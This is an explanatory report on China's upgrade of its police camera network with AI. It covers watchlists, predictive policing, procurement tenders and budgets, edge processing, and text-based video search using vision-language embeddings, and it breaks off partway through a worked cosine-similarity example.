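# Large language models and behavior prediction in Chinese policing

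## What could the old police surveillance network do, and why is it being upgraded?

Police forces in China are adding artificial intelligence to the world's largest video surveillance network, and the national government wants them to use it to intervene before crimes and protests happen. The additions include software that raises an alert when somebody on camera behaves unusually, and large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and can read, write, summarize and answer questions. Olcott (2026) described the purchases in the Financial Times article *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*. Chinese security officials call the wider effort "intelligentization". *The Future of China’s Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei, 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, presents it as a way for the Communist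 Party to manage threats to its own rule, which is a broader aim than fighting ordinary crime.

Most of the cameras date from the mid-2010s. They were mainly good for finding people the police already had on file, and much of the argument for the upgrade is that this is too limited.

### From a camera to an officer

The network grew out of a series of national campaigns: Safe Cities from 2003, Skynet from 2005, Smart Cities from 2012 and Sharp Eyes from 2015. Beijing set the goals and local governments bought the equipment. *State of Surveillance* (2020), an investigation by the US-based online magazine ChinaFile, traces Sharp Eyes to a policy that nine Party and government bodies issued in 2015. The campaign aimed to put cameras in every "key public space" by the end of 2020 and to connect the separate local networks. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) by the group Human Rights in China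 describes Sharp Eyes as still mainly rural, with nationwide real-time tracking and predictive policing as the end goal.

In 2019, officials in Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong province, planned to add 300 face-recognition cameras to more than 1,100 ordinary ones, with three cameras covering the bus station. They preferred places where people pass one at a time, because cameras capture each face clearly there. In a system like this, a camera photographs a visitor getting off a bus, and software converts her face into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that similar faces lie close together. The software compares it with the embeddings of photographs on a police watch list. If the distance to one of them falls below a set threshold, the software reports a match and sounds an alarm, and someone in the police station decides whether to send an officer.

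Users can adjust the threshold for a match. A looser threshold catches more wanted people but also leads police to stop more strangers who resemble them. ChinaFile found that police in Luchuan county, Guangxi, asked for a system that could hold five watch lists and sound a different alarm for each. A Party office in a Hangzhou district bought one with room for 999 lists, each with its own threshold.

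Number-plate cameras work in a similar way, but plates are easier to read. In 2016, officials in one district of Jinan wanted software that would alert officers by text whenever a car entered the area for the first time. Buyers also wanted to use faces to trace where people had been. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* describes requests for a tool that draws a person's route on a map after an operator selects several snapshots of them.

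*Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) describes Golden Shield, a national project that aims to link surveillance equipment with digitized personal records. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) examines a 2018 Tsinghua University handbook that contains screenshots of a police application in Hunan province. Officers there could follow a person's hotel check-ins in real time, look up train and air journeys, chart who phoned whom, and receive a warning when a "high risk" individual arrived in their area. They apparently needed a login and the right permissions, but no court order. By 2022, phone-tracking devices were also "everywhere", according to *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State* (Qian, Xiao and colleagues, 2022).

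Nearly all of this depends on a watchlist. If the visitor in Xiqiao is on one, the police may learn within moments where she is. If she is not, the comparison produces no alarm, and the police have only a picture, a time and a place, which can be very useful to a detective the following week but give an officer no reason to approach her today. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, told Olcott that the old system is "reactive" and poor at reading the intentions of people the police are not already watching.

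Some local governments tried to get more out of the old network. Authorities in Zhejiang and Guangxi asked for cameras that would sound an alert when a person paced back and forth, and others wanted alarms for abnormal crowds. Two counties in Gansu specified, in identical language, a daily point score for every individual on camera, with points for entering an area for the first time, appearing in a "high-risk zone" or going in without coming out. Officials therefore wanted to assess strangers before they had language models. But the Gansu score is crude, since a tourist who stayed the night would get points both for entering the area for the first time and for not leaving.

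### A patchwork of local systems

ChinaFile's study is the fullest account of how far the plans had progressed by 2020. Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg examined some 76,000 public notices of government purchases, planned or completed, dated between 2004 and May 2020. The number of notices for surveillance equipment and services grew by nearly 1,900 percent between 2010 and 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*. In 2019 alone, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the national total, bought such equipment or services. Mentions of face recognition increased mainly late in the decade. The phrase "human face" appeared in one notice of an awarded contract in 2009, about 350 in 2018, and 470 in 2019.

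Even then most cameras had no such function built in. Chongxin county in Gansu wanted nearly 400 new cameras in 2019 and listed five as compatible with face recognition: three for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists. (Any camera with a sharp enough picture can feed the same software, so counts like this understate what police could do later.)

The study's best-known finding is that coordination was only partial. More than 8,500 separate state and Party agencies awarded the roughly 22,000 contracts. The Ministry of Public Security and its branches alone ran at least six databases, including one for fugitives, one for migrants and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform known from Xinjiang. No single database held everything, the databases did not necessarily connect, and police could lose track of a person who crossed a county line. The 2015 policy had identified poor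 planning and unstandardized networks as problems, and local governments spent the following years trying to connect their systems. Beijing's city government, for instance, wanted one platform for some 200,000 cameras belonging to different departments.

Analysts disagree about how much the patchiness matters. Samantha Hoffman, then at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ChinaFile that outsiders overestimate the chaos, because the projects run for many years and have a good deal of standardization underneath. The data also end in May 2020, so they describe the network at the start of the current upgrade and don't show how fragmented it is now.

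Tender notices record what officials wanted, which may differ from what they installed, and vendors have reason to exaggerate. Results are much harder to document. In February 2020 police caught Xu Zhiyong, a civil rights lawyer who had hidden for nearly two months without using a mobile phone but had gone out for meals and exercise. Police may have found him through face recognition. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch said that proving this in any one case is like looking for "a needle in the sea".

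### The people who do the watching

Officials decide by hand whose faces go on a list. The main police category is "key persons", people under special watch. One city in Gansu included former prisoners, people serving sentences in the community, drug users, people with serious mental disorders, and petitioners, who take grievances against officials or neighbours to the authorities. The political scientist Jennifer Pan, whom ChinaFile quotes, describes key persons as people suspected of being likely to damage stability in the future. By that description, officials are already predicting behaviour when they put someone on the list.

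The police surveillance network gets much of its information from grid workers, community workers who each watch an assigned block of homes and report incidents to the local authorities. The arrangement dates to Shanghai in 2004, according to Thornton's *Going Xianzhong Mode* (2025). A former mayor of Guangzhou said in 2016 that a worker with 200 families should roughly remember who lived there after one month, know each family's basic situation after three, and be able to count every member after six. Workers now upload their reports through a dedicated app, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and official language.

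In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends more on labor and organization than on equipment, with many people across many bodies watching those the Party distrusts. *Winter is Coming*, a December 2024 analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, summarizes his account as "preventive repression" through "distributed surveillance". Police in the city of Yinchuan publicized an incident that illustrates this. A grid worker got a tip about a quarrel between neighbours, which a street camera would have done little to detect before it reached the street. The worker visited, calmed both sides and followed a set procedure for settling disputes.

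Thornton reports that some indebted local governments have left grid workers unpaid for six months or more, and have recruited food delivery drivers as part-time or volunteer lookouts in exchange for free food and drink or credit towards Party membership. Officials who cannot pay grid workers have a reason to want software that promises to do some of their work, if they can afford it.

### The attacks of November 2024

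On the evening of 11 November 2024, a 62-year-old pensioner, Fan Weiqiu, drove a new SUV into people exercising at a sports center in Zhuhai, Guangdong, killing at least 35 and seriously injuring 43. Police said he was angry about the division of property in his divorce. Five days later, a 21-year-old former student who had failed to get his diploma and resented his internship pay stabbed eight people to death and wounded 17 in Wuxi. Three days after that, a man with investment losses and family troubles drove into a crowd outside a primary school in Changde, Hunan, and injured 30 people, 18 of them schoolchildren.

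Chinese internet users call such attacks "revenge against society". Thornton describes them as rising since at least 2000, with 2024 the bloodiest year on record, but censorship makes the counts hard to trust. One study she cites found 141 publicly reported attacks and 629 deaths since 2000. Another found at least 171 attacks and at least 1,799 deaths in just the ten years before the Zhuhai attack. The first study counted 17 attacks in 2024, only one more than in 2018. The three attacks in quick succession probably mattered more to the government than the trend did.

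The attacks mattered because the attackers' troubles, which included divorce, a missing diploma and bad investments, are not among the grounds for special watch in the Gansu list. Local officials responded by widening the categories. Officials in Zhuhai called for screening of people with "four no's and five losses". The no's are no spouse, no child, no steady job or income, and no property, and the losses are failed investments, frustrations in life, troubled relationships, psychological imbalance and mental disorder.

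One neighbourhood office in Suzhou recorded sending out 3,800 community officials, police, grid workers and others for this sort of search. They registered 81,000 residents, about 21 for each searcher, and found 83 people with some of the "five losses". Forty-eight of them were listed because of failed investments. Because bad investments are common and massacres are extremely rare, nearly everyone on such a list will be harmless.

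### What "prediction" can mean

Predictive policing uses data to estimate where crime or disorder will occur, or who will be involved, so that police can act beforehand. Sprick (2019), in *Predictive Policing in China*, describes the Chinese version as part of a policy of maintaining social stability that covers a growing range of social issues.

Forecasts about places use the times and addresses of past incidents. Software ranks streets or districts by, for example, the number of burglaries predicted for the next week, and commanders send patrols to the top of the ranking. Forecasts about persons rank individuals. In 2017, police in the Xiangfang district of Harbin wanted to buy a module that would learn from case files on "terrorism and violence" and then classify "all people" to identify those with the potential to become involved. Both kinds of forecast rely on police files, which record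 what the police heard about and acted on, so a heavily watched group will look more criminal for that reason alone. A wrong forecast about a street wastes a patrol and may annoy residents, while one about a person puts somebody under watch for something they were never going to do.

People who sell, buy and write about these systems also use "prediction" for three different achievements.

- *Detecting* an event means recognizing something already under way, such as a crowd forming or a car swerving. The event is in the footage, so an officer can check the alert by looking.
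- *Forecasting* means estimating what has not happened yet. One case proves little, because a street with a 10 percent risk of a burglary will usually have none. The test is whether, over many cases, events occur about as often as the software said they would. Police who act on a forecast also disturb the test, since afterwards nobody can be sure whether they prevented the crime or it was never coming.
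- *Inferring an intention* means concluding from outward signs what a particular person means to do. No camera records an intention. The software has to go by conduct, and the same conduct usually has many innocent explanations.

An "early warning" can mean detecting something that is already happening or inferring what someone intends to do. Olcott's list of what the newer cameras "predict" includes erratic driving and crowd build-ups, which are examples of detection. It also includes lingering by a bridge as a sign of suicide, which is an inference about intention.

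The Zhuhai attack shows how much these capabilities differ in practice. Intrusion-detection software could have sounded an alarm when Fan smashed through the turnstiles, minutes at most before he reached the running track. Police might have forecast from past attacks that another was likely somewhere in China that winter, but that would have been too vague to protect anyone in Zhuhai. To stop him earlier, they had to know what he meant to do. There were outward signs. He had bought the SUV the week before and fitted a heavy bumper, and on the previous evening he had driven to the same sports center, seen a group of dancers in front of the turnstiles and turned around. In hindsight that was a rehearsal or a first attempt, but on camera it would have looked like a driver deciding not to park there.

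### The order from Beijing

The Financial Times links the upgrade to the street violence. It reports that public security minister Wang Xiaohong issued a directive in 2024 telling police to improve their equipment and move towards predictive policing with more advanced AI. The article doesn't give the directive's title or exact date, and the sequence of events that year suggests that the violence was only part of the reason for the upgrade.

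In a speech to police chiefs from across the country on 14 January 2024, Wang stressed the modernization of police work and urged forces to safeguard political security and social stability, according to an official report carried by China's State Council. The same meeting decided that local forces would make more use of big data, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's police pledge to build 'new quality combat capacity'*, whose title uses Wang's phrase for high-tech policing. Provinces and cities then promised to get better at predicting and preventing risks. The ministry's list of risks included phone scams, political rumours and "subversive activities". One county police chief in Hebei described a change from passive to "active, preventive" policing. In May, the national Public Security Work Conference called for AI throughout police work, according to Sha, Zhang and colleagues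 (2025) in *Current Status and Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Application in Police Law Enforcement*.

All of that came before the Zhuhai attack. Wang's next major order came ten days after it, on 21 November, when he told local chiefs by video to prepare for "Operation Winter" and prevent more "extreme cases". The Jamestown Foundation counted at least 19 provincial-level police bodies that had held meetings about the operation by 2 December. In the same weeks, the Party commission that oversees the police and courts asked for "precise predictions" and "accurate early warnings". In practice, though, the operation consisted largely of patrols, drones, ordinary policing and barriers against cars, including 35 sets of barriers around schools and other public places in one county in Gansu.

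The directive in the newspaper's account therefore looks more like the program of January and May than like Operation Winter. If so, the push for prediction began before the worst attacks, which then gave it urgency and a public justification. Schwarck reported that Meng Jianzhu, then the Party's security chief, had already briefed the country's top leaders in 2017 on using AI to predict threats to social order.

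National AI policy also encourages the upgrade. Premier Li Qiang introduced the "AI+" initiative in 2024 to spread AI through every sector of the economy and society. His report to the legislature included "social governance", an official term that covers monitoring and containing unrest. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, added that AI and humans should work together in a security system with "early warning systems", the China Media Project reports. Official media already credit the policy with results. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety and points to a 12.8 percent fall in criminal cases in 2025. One year's fall is not enough to support that claim, because many things affect the number of recorded cases, including how police record them.

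Officers closer to the work have sounded less sure. Cheng and Ye, who work for the police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang, write in *Challenges and Reflections on the Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2024) that "smart" policing aims to move from early warning to prediction. In practice, they write, forces tend to treat AI as a local showpiece, without an overall plan. Money is also short. Government spending on security grew by just over 3 percent in 2023, which Thornton says was the smallest rise under Xi Jinping outside the pandemic years, and most of that spending comes from local governments that are already deep in debt.

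## What did the Financial Times report, and what are police buying?

Eleanor Olcott reported from Beijing in 2026 that local governments across China were installing new AI surveillance systems. She had interviewed people who knew the contracts and read more than a dozen procurement documents, including 12 tenders (public documents listing what a government body wants to buy and at what price). By her account, the old network has ageing hardware, incompatible software and few AI functions. The new equipment can interpret a scene, pick out patterns of behavior and find footage from a written description, so police need to spend far less time going through recordings.

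Most of her unnamed sources seem to work in the industry, and she quotes no police officer. The sources include an executive and a salesperson at Hikvision, a Hangzhou company that is China's biggest maker of video surveillance equipment, and another person familiar with its business. Such people know what police order and what it costs, but they are less reliable on whether the equipment works, because they want to sell it. Some of what they told Olcott is easier to believe because it goes against that interest, such as their complaints that governments find the new cameras too expensive or don't pay their bills.

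She quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who called the old system "reactive" and said the recent street attacks had exposed its limits. She also quotes Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, who said the philosophy behind Chinese surveillance "is becoming more comprehensive". Human rights groups warned that authorities can now monitor behavior on an unprecedented scale. Hikvision replied that its products "record the objective, real world" and take over routine tasks that people used to do by hand.

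The company's reply doesn't really contradict the warning. Police had far more footage than they had staff to watch it, which protected anyone not important enough to justify an officer's time. A product that only automates routine watching removes that protection, even if it never predicts anything.

### What the systems are supposed to predict

Olcott opens by writing that the overhaul gives the state more automated powers to "predict potential unrest in real time". She later gives examples of what the new systems "predict and issue alerts for": erratic driving, crowd build-ups, unauthorized entry, and suicidal behavior such as lingering by bridges. She introduces the list with "including", so there may be others, but the article gives only these four.

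Swerving, crowding and trespassing are already happening when a camera detects them, so an alert only lets officers know sooner. But the software has to predict what the person by the bridge will do next.

The article describes no system that forecasts where street crime or traffic accidents will happen. On these subjects, Olcott reports only that authorities already use the existing network to reduce street crime and that it has helped improve road safety. She also doesn't explain how software would predict unrest. The closest item on her list is the crowd alert, which can go off only once people have begun to gather. The alert could still matter a great deal to the people in the crowd, because police who arrive in the first ten minutes can disperse a protest that they might have to negotiate with an hour later.

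Pei's criticism of the old system explains why officials want one that can read people's intentions, but it isn't evidence that the new cameras can do so. Olcott doesn't quote Pei as saying that they can.

Chinese officials have long wanted to predict crime. In 2017, the Financial Times published Yang and Ju's *China seeks glimpse of citizens' future with crime-predicting AI*, which quoted Li Meng, then vice-minister of science and technology, as saying that with good use of smart systems "we can know beforehand" who might be a terrorist. Cloud Walk, a face-recognition company, was already running trials. Nine years later, the functions Olcott could document were mainly searching footage and raising alerts.

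Summaries of her article often add figures that it doesn't contain. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* is mostly faithful, but it says local authorities are equipping "millions of old cameras", a number that Olcott never gives. Some machine-generated summaries also add camera counts and budgets.

### The purchases

Yaodu, a town in Sichuan province, set aside Rmb900,000 (about $132,000) for 175 high-definition cameras with an "intelligent video analysis system" that can detect abnormal behavior and trigger alerts. This is the only purchase for which Olcott gives both a price and a quantity. It comes to about Rmb5,100, or roughly $760, for each camera and its share of the software. That is a small sum for a system that can really predict behavior, but software is cheap to copy, and the price alone isn't enough to judge what the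 system can do.

The *Lingchuan County Sharp Eyes Project* (2026) is a more ordinary contract. The Party commission that oversees law enforcement in Lingchuan, a county in Guangxi, agreed to pay a branch of China Mobile Rmb5,517,792 to maintain 2,254 existing camera points, or Rmb2,448 each. The company has to replace worn-out equipment, inspect the cameras daily and keep the footage viewable and searchable around the clock. Yaodu is paying about twice as much per camera, but for new equipment with analysis. Chinese governments spend much of their surveillance money on upkeep like Lingchuan's.

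Police in Datong issued the other tender that Olcott describes. It lists many Hikvision products, including AI cameras that identify a person's gender, posture and clothing. These functions describe people but don't predict their behavior. They let an officer narrow a search to men in dark jackets, for example, and may supply data to other software.

The police in Yuzhou (2026), a city in Henan, published a specification that shows how such a camera works. They wanted 160 plain dome cameras and a more capable two-lens device for their vehicle-licensing office. By default, the two-lens device photographs every person, car and bicycle that passes and records their attributes. Operators can switch it to capturing faces, monitoring a road, or comparing passers-by with targets stored on the device itself. Police are therefore putting this equipment in places people visit for routine errands, such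 as registering a car or renewing a license, as well as in sensitive ones. The initial deployments Olcott heard about were concentrated in crowded city areas, including zones around military facilities and government buildings.

Some purchases in the same price range are clearly for detective work. In August 2026, police in Xuchang (2026), also in Henan, offered up to Rmb2.62 million for equipment that quickly searches large volumes of video, including a portable version for a single officer. The tender describes the whole project as equipment for video investigation, and such investigation normally starts after a crime.

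Others buy connections between systems. Shanghai's airport police budgeted Rmb1.84 million in a tender for *Hardware Equipment* (2026) to send all the video from their camera network to the separate network officers use, and to connect both to the city's main police platform. The city's rail and bus police (2026) budgeted Rmb4.26 million for their part of a video network called City Eye. Police are evidently still spending money on the patchwork of systems that ChinaFile documented in 2020. Mei calls the national AI program "a workaround, not a restructuring" because Xi Jinping has centralized political authority over internal security without changing the fragmented bureaucracy underneath. In Mei's account, AI platforms are meant to let the central leadership see across that bureaucracy. The Shanghai tenders fit this description because each force keeps its own system and pays for a link.

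### How much money is involved

The budgets in Olcott's 12 tenders ran from just under Rmb1 million to about Rmb10 million per district. Unnamed analysts put spending on the first generation, including installation, at Rmb300 billion. She concludes that authorities are adding AI functions to existing infrastructure rather than rebuilding it.

A rough calculation supports her. China has about 2,800 counties and urban districts. If every one of them spent Rmb10 million, the top of the range, the total would be

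2,800 × Rmb10 million = Rmb28 billion,

or a little over 9 percent of the first-generation estimate. At Rmb1 million each it would be Rmb2.8 billion, less than 1 percent.

At Yaodu's price, Rmb28 billion would pay for about 5.4 million cameras. McGregor (2020), in *The world's largest surveillance system is growing—and so is the backlash*, wrote that China had over half of the world's surveillance cameras in use. A Hikvision release on PR Newswire, *How large-scale AI drives the evolution of video encoding to intelligent understanding* (2026), refers to hundreds of millions of cameras worldwide. If both are right, China has more than 100 million, and the money would replace around 5 percent of them at most. Many of those cameras belong to shops and housing blocks rather than the police, so the money could replace a larger share of police cameras, though probably still a minority.

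Rmb28 billion may be too low as a ceiling. Some tenders exceed Olcott's range. Putuo district in Shanghai budgeted Rmb16.5 million for its 2026 upgrade of neighborhood video platforms, and a single district can issue several tenders in a year through different offices. More importantly, some of these budgets recur. In a tender for public-safety video surveillance (2026), the town of Huating, on the edge of Shanghai, set aside Rmb6.5 million to rent a complete camera network from 22 September 2026 to 30 June 2027, including equipment, maintenance and the right to use the pictures. The town won't own the equipment when the rental ends and will have to pay again. If every county spent Rmb10 million every year, the total would pass Rmb300 billion in about 11 years.

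The estimate could also be too high, because the 12 tenders come from places that decided to buy, and poorer counties may buy nothing for years. The two generations are also hard to compare, because the first included spending on poles, cables and control rooms that the second can reuse. Still, the calculation is good enough to show that the current upgrade is much cheaper than the original network. The lower cost doesn't mean the upgrade is less important, because Chinese governments have already paid for the expensive part of surveillance, which was getting the cameras onto the streets.

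Cameras can also account for well under half of a contract. The police in Changzhou (2023), in Jiangsu, signed an itemized contract for Rmb15.88 million. The cameras and other street equipment cost Rmb4.45 million, or 28 percent. The video-sharing platform cost Rmb4.24 million, and connecting cameras that belong to outside organizations cost Rmb3.53 million. The rest went on back-end equipment, rented fiber lines and maintenance software. Yaodu's Rmb5,100 per camera may likewise cover much besides the camera.

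### Where the analysis happens

Much of the new spending goes to edge processing, in which the camera or a nearby server, rather than a central data center, analyses the footage. A picture can pass through up to three stages.

1. **The camera.** A sensor turns light into raw data. A chip converts the data into an image and runs a small neural network, which finds each person or vehicle, cuts out a picture and attaches labels such as clothing or car color. The camera can then send the cut-out and the labels and leave most of the video behind.
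2. **The local server.** Older cameras can only film. They send their video to an intermediary server, which used to collect it and pass it on. Some authorities are replacing these servers with what Olcott's sources call "AI PCs", which analyse the video on the spot. The old camera stays on its pole, and the box does the work that its chip cannot.
3. **The data center.** Central computers store records from the whole city and compare them. A single camera can report that a man in a red jacket walked past. To find out where he went next, somebody has to bring together the records of many cameras.

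Police were buying cameras that could analyze video before language models were added. The Hikvision camera that Changzhou police chose in a December 2022 tender already had a four-core chip that could perform two trillion simple calculations a second, enough to label people and vehicles by itself. According to Olcott, products with embedded language models have appeared over the past two years, on more powerful chips. She doesn't specify which parts run in the camera and which in the server. The language models let an officer type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching footage, whereas the older systems needed a picture to search with.

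Sending cut-out pictures instead of video saves a lot of data. If each camera sent compressed high-definition video at 4 megabits a second, it would send about 43 gigabytes a day, and Yaodu's 175 cameras together would need a connection of 700 megabits a second. The police in Dongxing, a border city in Guangxi, rent lines for their Skynet cameras that carry 30 megabits a second each, so Yaodu's video would fill more than 23 of them. If each camera instead sent 2,600 cut-out pictures a day of 100 kilobytes each, it would send 0.26 gigabytes, less than a hundredth as much. Police who rent their lines and cloud computing by capacity can therefore spend less on both.

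Storage also costs less if the camera or server can identify which footage is worth keeping. According to PR Newswire, about 70 percent of security video shows static or low-value scenes. Hikvision (2026) advertises an AI compression method that it says cuts storage by 30 to 50 percent on average. Both numbers come from a company that sells compression, but the first seems plausible because cameras often record empty scenes, such as car parks at night.

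Experts told Olcott that local processing also shortens the time between a suspicious act and an alert. This is probably true, mainly because it adds capacity. A central computer can analyse only so many live streams at once, and footage from the remaining cameras stays in storage until someone asks for it. If every camera or local server does its own analysis, all of them can raise alerts at the same time. The shorter distance the data travels probably matters less, since Dongxing's police require an average delay of no more than 10 milliseconds on their lines, while an officer needs minutes to reach the scene.

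Beihai, another city in Guangxi, gives an idea of the numbers. In the maintenance plan for *Beihai Safe City Phase III*, which covers 2026 to 2028, the city's police describe a platform that accepts live video from 322 cameras and still pictures from 2,800. They want to add 6,200 more cameras that send pictures and none that send video. The platform would then have 9,322 feeds, and all but 322 of them would deliver pictures. (The average works out at about 2,600 pictures per feed per day, which is where the figure in the example above comes from.)

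Beihai also shows why data centers will not disappear. The police there want to raise the center's capacity from 7.7 million to 24.5 million images a day, so that it can reconstruct people's routes across the city. Police in Shanghai's Pudong district issued a tender in April 2026 for *Expansion of Video Image Analysis Computing Power* (2026). Cameras that do more of their own analysis produce more labelled pictures for police to compare, so total spending on central computers may rise even though edge processing lowers the cost of handling each camera.

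The Beihai police attribute the expansion to operational needs and to an assessment by the provincial public security department. A city's purchase of a technology therefore doesn't prove that its officers find it useful, since their superiors may be assessing them on whether they have it.

### The suppliers, and why the upgrade is slow

Hikvision dominates Olcott's account, but it seldom appears as a bidder. Its distributors bid instead, as they did in Datong. Changzhou's police bought Hikvision cameras from another technology firm, which assembled the whole system. These indirect sales make it difficult to calculate Hikvision's earnings from the upgrade using contracts, and they put some distance between the manufacturer and the police who use its products.

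Hikvision makes bolder claims about its technology in advertisements than it did in its reply to the Financial Times. Its *Guanlan AI Applications* (2026), a press release about the large AI models it had launched more than a year earlier, says that video systems now truly "understand". A buyer who reads this will expect the technology to do more than digitize routine tasks.

Olcott names Huawei as the other big company with such products but doesn't describe a Huawei contract. *Research and Application of an Intelligent Police Early-Warning System Based on Large Models* (Zhang and Cai, 2026) proposes a system that combines different kinds of police data to rank risks. Zhang works for Huawei and Cai for Guangdong province's public security department, which is separate evidence that Huawei works with the police. The paper is more about the software behind the cameras than the cameras themselves.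 It is also a research proposal, so it doesn't show that police use the system.

Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics supplies the chips that let Hikvision's devices process raw image data without outside help, according to one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter. Fullhan's financial disclosures show rapid growth, which Olcott ties to the upgrade. The link to Hikvision rests on that one source, but if the account is right, Fullhan's sales could be a useful indirect measure of how quickly AI cameras are spreading. They are perhaps a better measure than tenders, because they count chips sold rather than what a county wants to buy.

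Price is the first obstacle to replacing old cameras. A Hikvision salesperson told Olcott that AI cameras can cost up to three times as much as older ones, and that some authorities don't want to replace everything. Many of their existing cameras need attention after a decade of hot, humid summers, but a local government can put off replacing them for a long time if they still produce a picture. The "AI PC" suits such governments because one new box can serve a group of old cameras. It also makes the upgrade almost invisible, since someone walking past a camera that has been there since 2016 can't tell that software now analyses what it films.

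The other obstacle is customers who pay late or not at all. In 2024 Hikvision announced it was leaving five contracts in Xinjiang, and a person with direct knowledge told Olcott that payment problems were the cause. Even under normal terms, suppliers wait for much of their money. Police in Shanghai's Huangpu district, who budgeted Rmb3.5 million to maintain their image-sensing system in 2026, will pay half when they sign and the rest only after the contractor finishes the work and passes an audit. Such terms are riskier for a company that has to buy hardware in advance, and it will hesitate to work for a county that is already in debt.

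Another of Olcott's sources, who is familiar with Hikvision's business, still expected government investment to rise quickly because Beijing had made it "very clear" to companies that they must put more AI into cameras. But that pressure doesn't provide local governments with money, and how soon most police forces meet the goals in Wang Xiaohong's 2024 directive will depend on local budgets.

### What a tender can prove

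A tender is good evidence of what police intend to buy, the specification and the maximum price. For example, Datong's request for cameras that record gender and posture is strong evidence that its police want to record both. A signed contract, like those from Changzhou and Lingchuan, also establishes who agreed to supply what.

A tender can name a brand that the buyer doesn't end up purchasing. In a 2026 public tender from Nanning for the expansion of a video platform, the buyer lists Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview as reference brands but accepts equivalent products, so any of the three or another company could have won. A long list of Hikvision products, as in Datong, is a stronger hint of what was bought, but the contract or the delivered goods would confirm it.

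Dongxing's police ask for lines that lose no more than 0.5 percent of their data packets, which an engineer can measure. But there is no way to check whether a camera achieves "all-round situational awareness", as Yuzhou's police require. Someone may well have copied that phrase from a sales brochure. For alerts about abnormal behavior, the useful figure would be precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be right. Olcott's article doesn't give this figure for any of the four behaviors on her list.

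It is even harder to establish whether and how police use the systems. A tender doesn't show whether the supplier delivered, whether anyone switched the alerts on, whether officers later muted them because of false alarms, or whom the police watched. The only result in Olcott's article comes from Hangzhou, Hikvision's home city, where industry executives said the new servers had an immediate effect: "It saves a lot of time." That is believable, but the article doesn't report that the Hangzhou police stopped a crime they would otherwise have missed.

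Twelve tenders are also too few to measure how common these purchases are in a country with some 2,800 counties and districts, and Olcott doesn't explain how she chose them. Larger collections can also be unrepresentative because of how the records were chosen. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a research group, of more than 300,000 procurement records from Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Mishel Kondi, who wrote the study, found the records by searching for terms that the security system commonly uses. This is a sensible way to find surveillance projects, but it misses offices that bought nothing or described the purchase in more general terms, as the Shanghai airport police did with "Hardware Equipment".

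Repeat orders seem to be better evidence, since a police force that buys the same system twice has presumably found some use for it, though that use may not be accurate prediction. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies AI and surveillance at the University of California San Diego, argues in the New York Times article *China's security state sells an AI dream* (2025) that surveillance doesn't have to be very accurate to have the desired effect, because people who believe they are being watched will think twice before doing anything the government might dislike. If she is right, a police force could be satisfied with cameras whose alerts are mostly wrong, and would have little reason to measure their error rate.

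## How can officers search video by typing a description?

If a shopkeeper tells the police that a woman in a red hat stole a phone from his counter, an officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat", the example in Olcott's article. A few seconds later she gets a page of small pictures, each linked to a camera and a time, and can click on one to play the clip. The search is fast because the software already analyzed each scene around the time the camera filmed it and stored the results as numbers. It only has to compare the officer's sentence with those numbers, and nobody has to label the footage beforehand.

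### Photographs, tags and open language

The oldest automatic method of searching video is the one used in face recognition, which starts from a photograph. It works well if the police have a clear picture of a thief, but they can't use it if all they have is a shopkeeper's description of the thief's hat.

Hikvision's product page shows how the company moved away from that. Its first tool, Smart Search, let an operator draw a box on the screen and find the clips in which something appeared inside it. With the next, AcuSearch, an operator clicked on a person or car to find its other appearances. With the current tool, AcuSeek, the operator types a query. Dahua, a competitor, sells a similar tool called WizSeek, which it describes in *Constant Evolution for the Intelligent AIoT Future*.

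Many older systems could also filter footage by tags, such as the sex, posture and clothing that Datong's police wanted their cameras to record. But somebody has to choose the list of tags in advance. *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) combines four research datasets that have between 26 and 76 tags each. If a list has "hat" but no colors for hats, an officer looking for a red hat gets everyone in a hat. If it has no tag for crutches, she can't search for them, even when they are clearly visible in the footage.

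Tags remain in use. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's 2026 draft standard, *Technical requirements for intelligent application adaptation of video and image sensing*, still defines set records for the attributes of faces, people and vehicles. Tags are quick to filter and easy to combine, and they work better than the newer method for searches that use the word "not".

With open-language search, users are not limited to a preset list of tags. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, Schneier quotes a separate Financial Times article about intelligence services outside China. It reports that older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while the new ones accept almost any. One of its examples is a search for two men handing a bag to each other, which the designer of a tag list probably wouldn't think to include.

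### How a sentence and a picture become comparable

The search software uses a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together. The usual type for search has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length, often 512 numbers. The model learns to make the embeddings of a picture and a fitting sentence point in nearly the same direction. The direction of the whole list is what matters, and the individual numbers have no names such as "redness" or "hat".

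The standard measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity. For a query *q* and an image *v* it is

cos(*q*, *v*) = (*q* · *v*) / (|*q*| × |*v*|),

where *q* · *v* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |*q*| and |*v*| are the lengths of the two lists as arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

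With only two numbers per embedding, the calculation fits on a napkin. Let the query "a woman wearing a red hat" be (0.6, 0.8), and let the system hold two pictures, A at (0.8, 0.6) and B at (1, 0). All three arrows have length 1, so the division changes nothing:

- Picture A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- Picture B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

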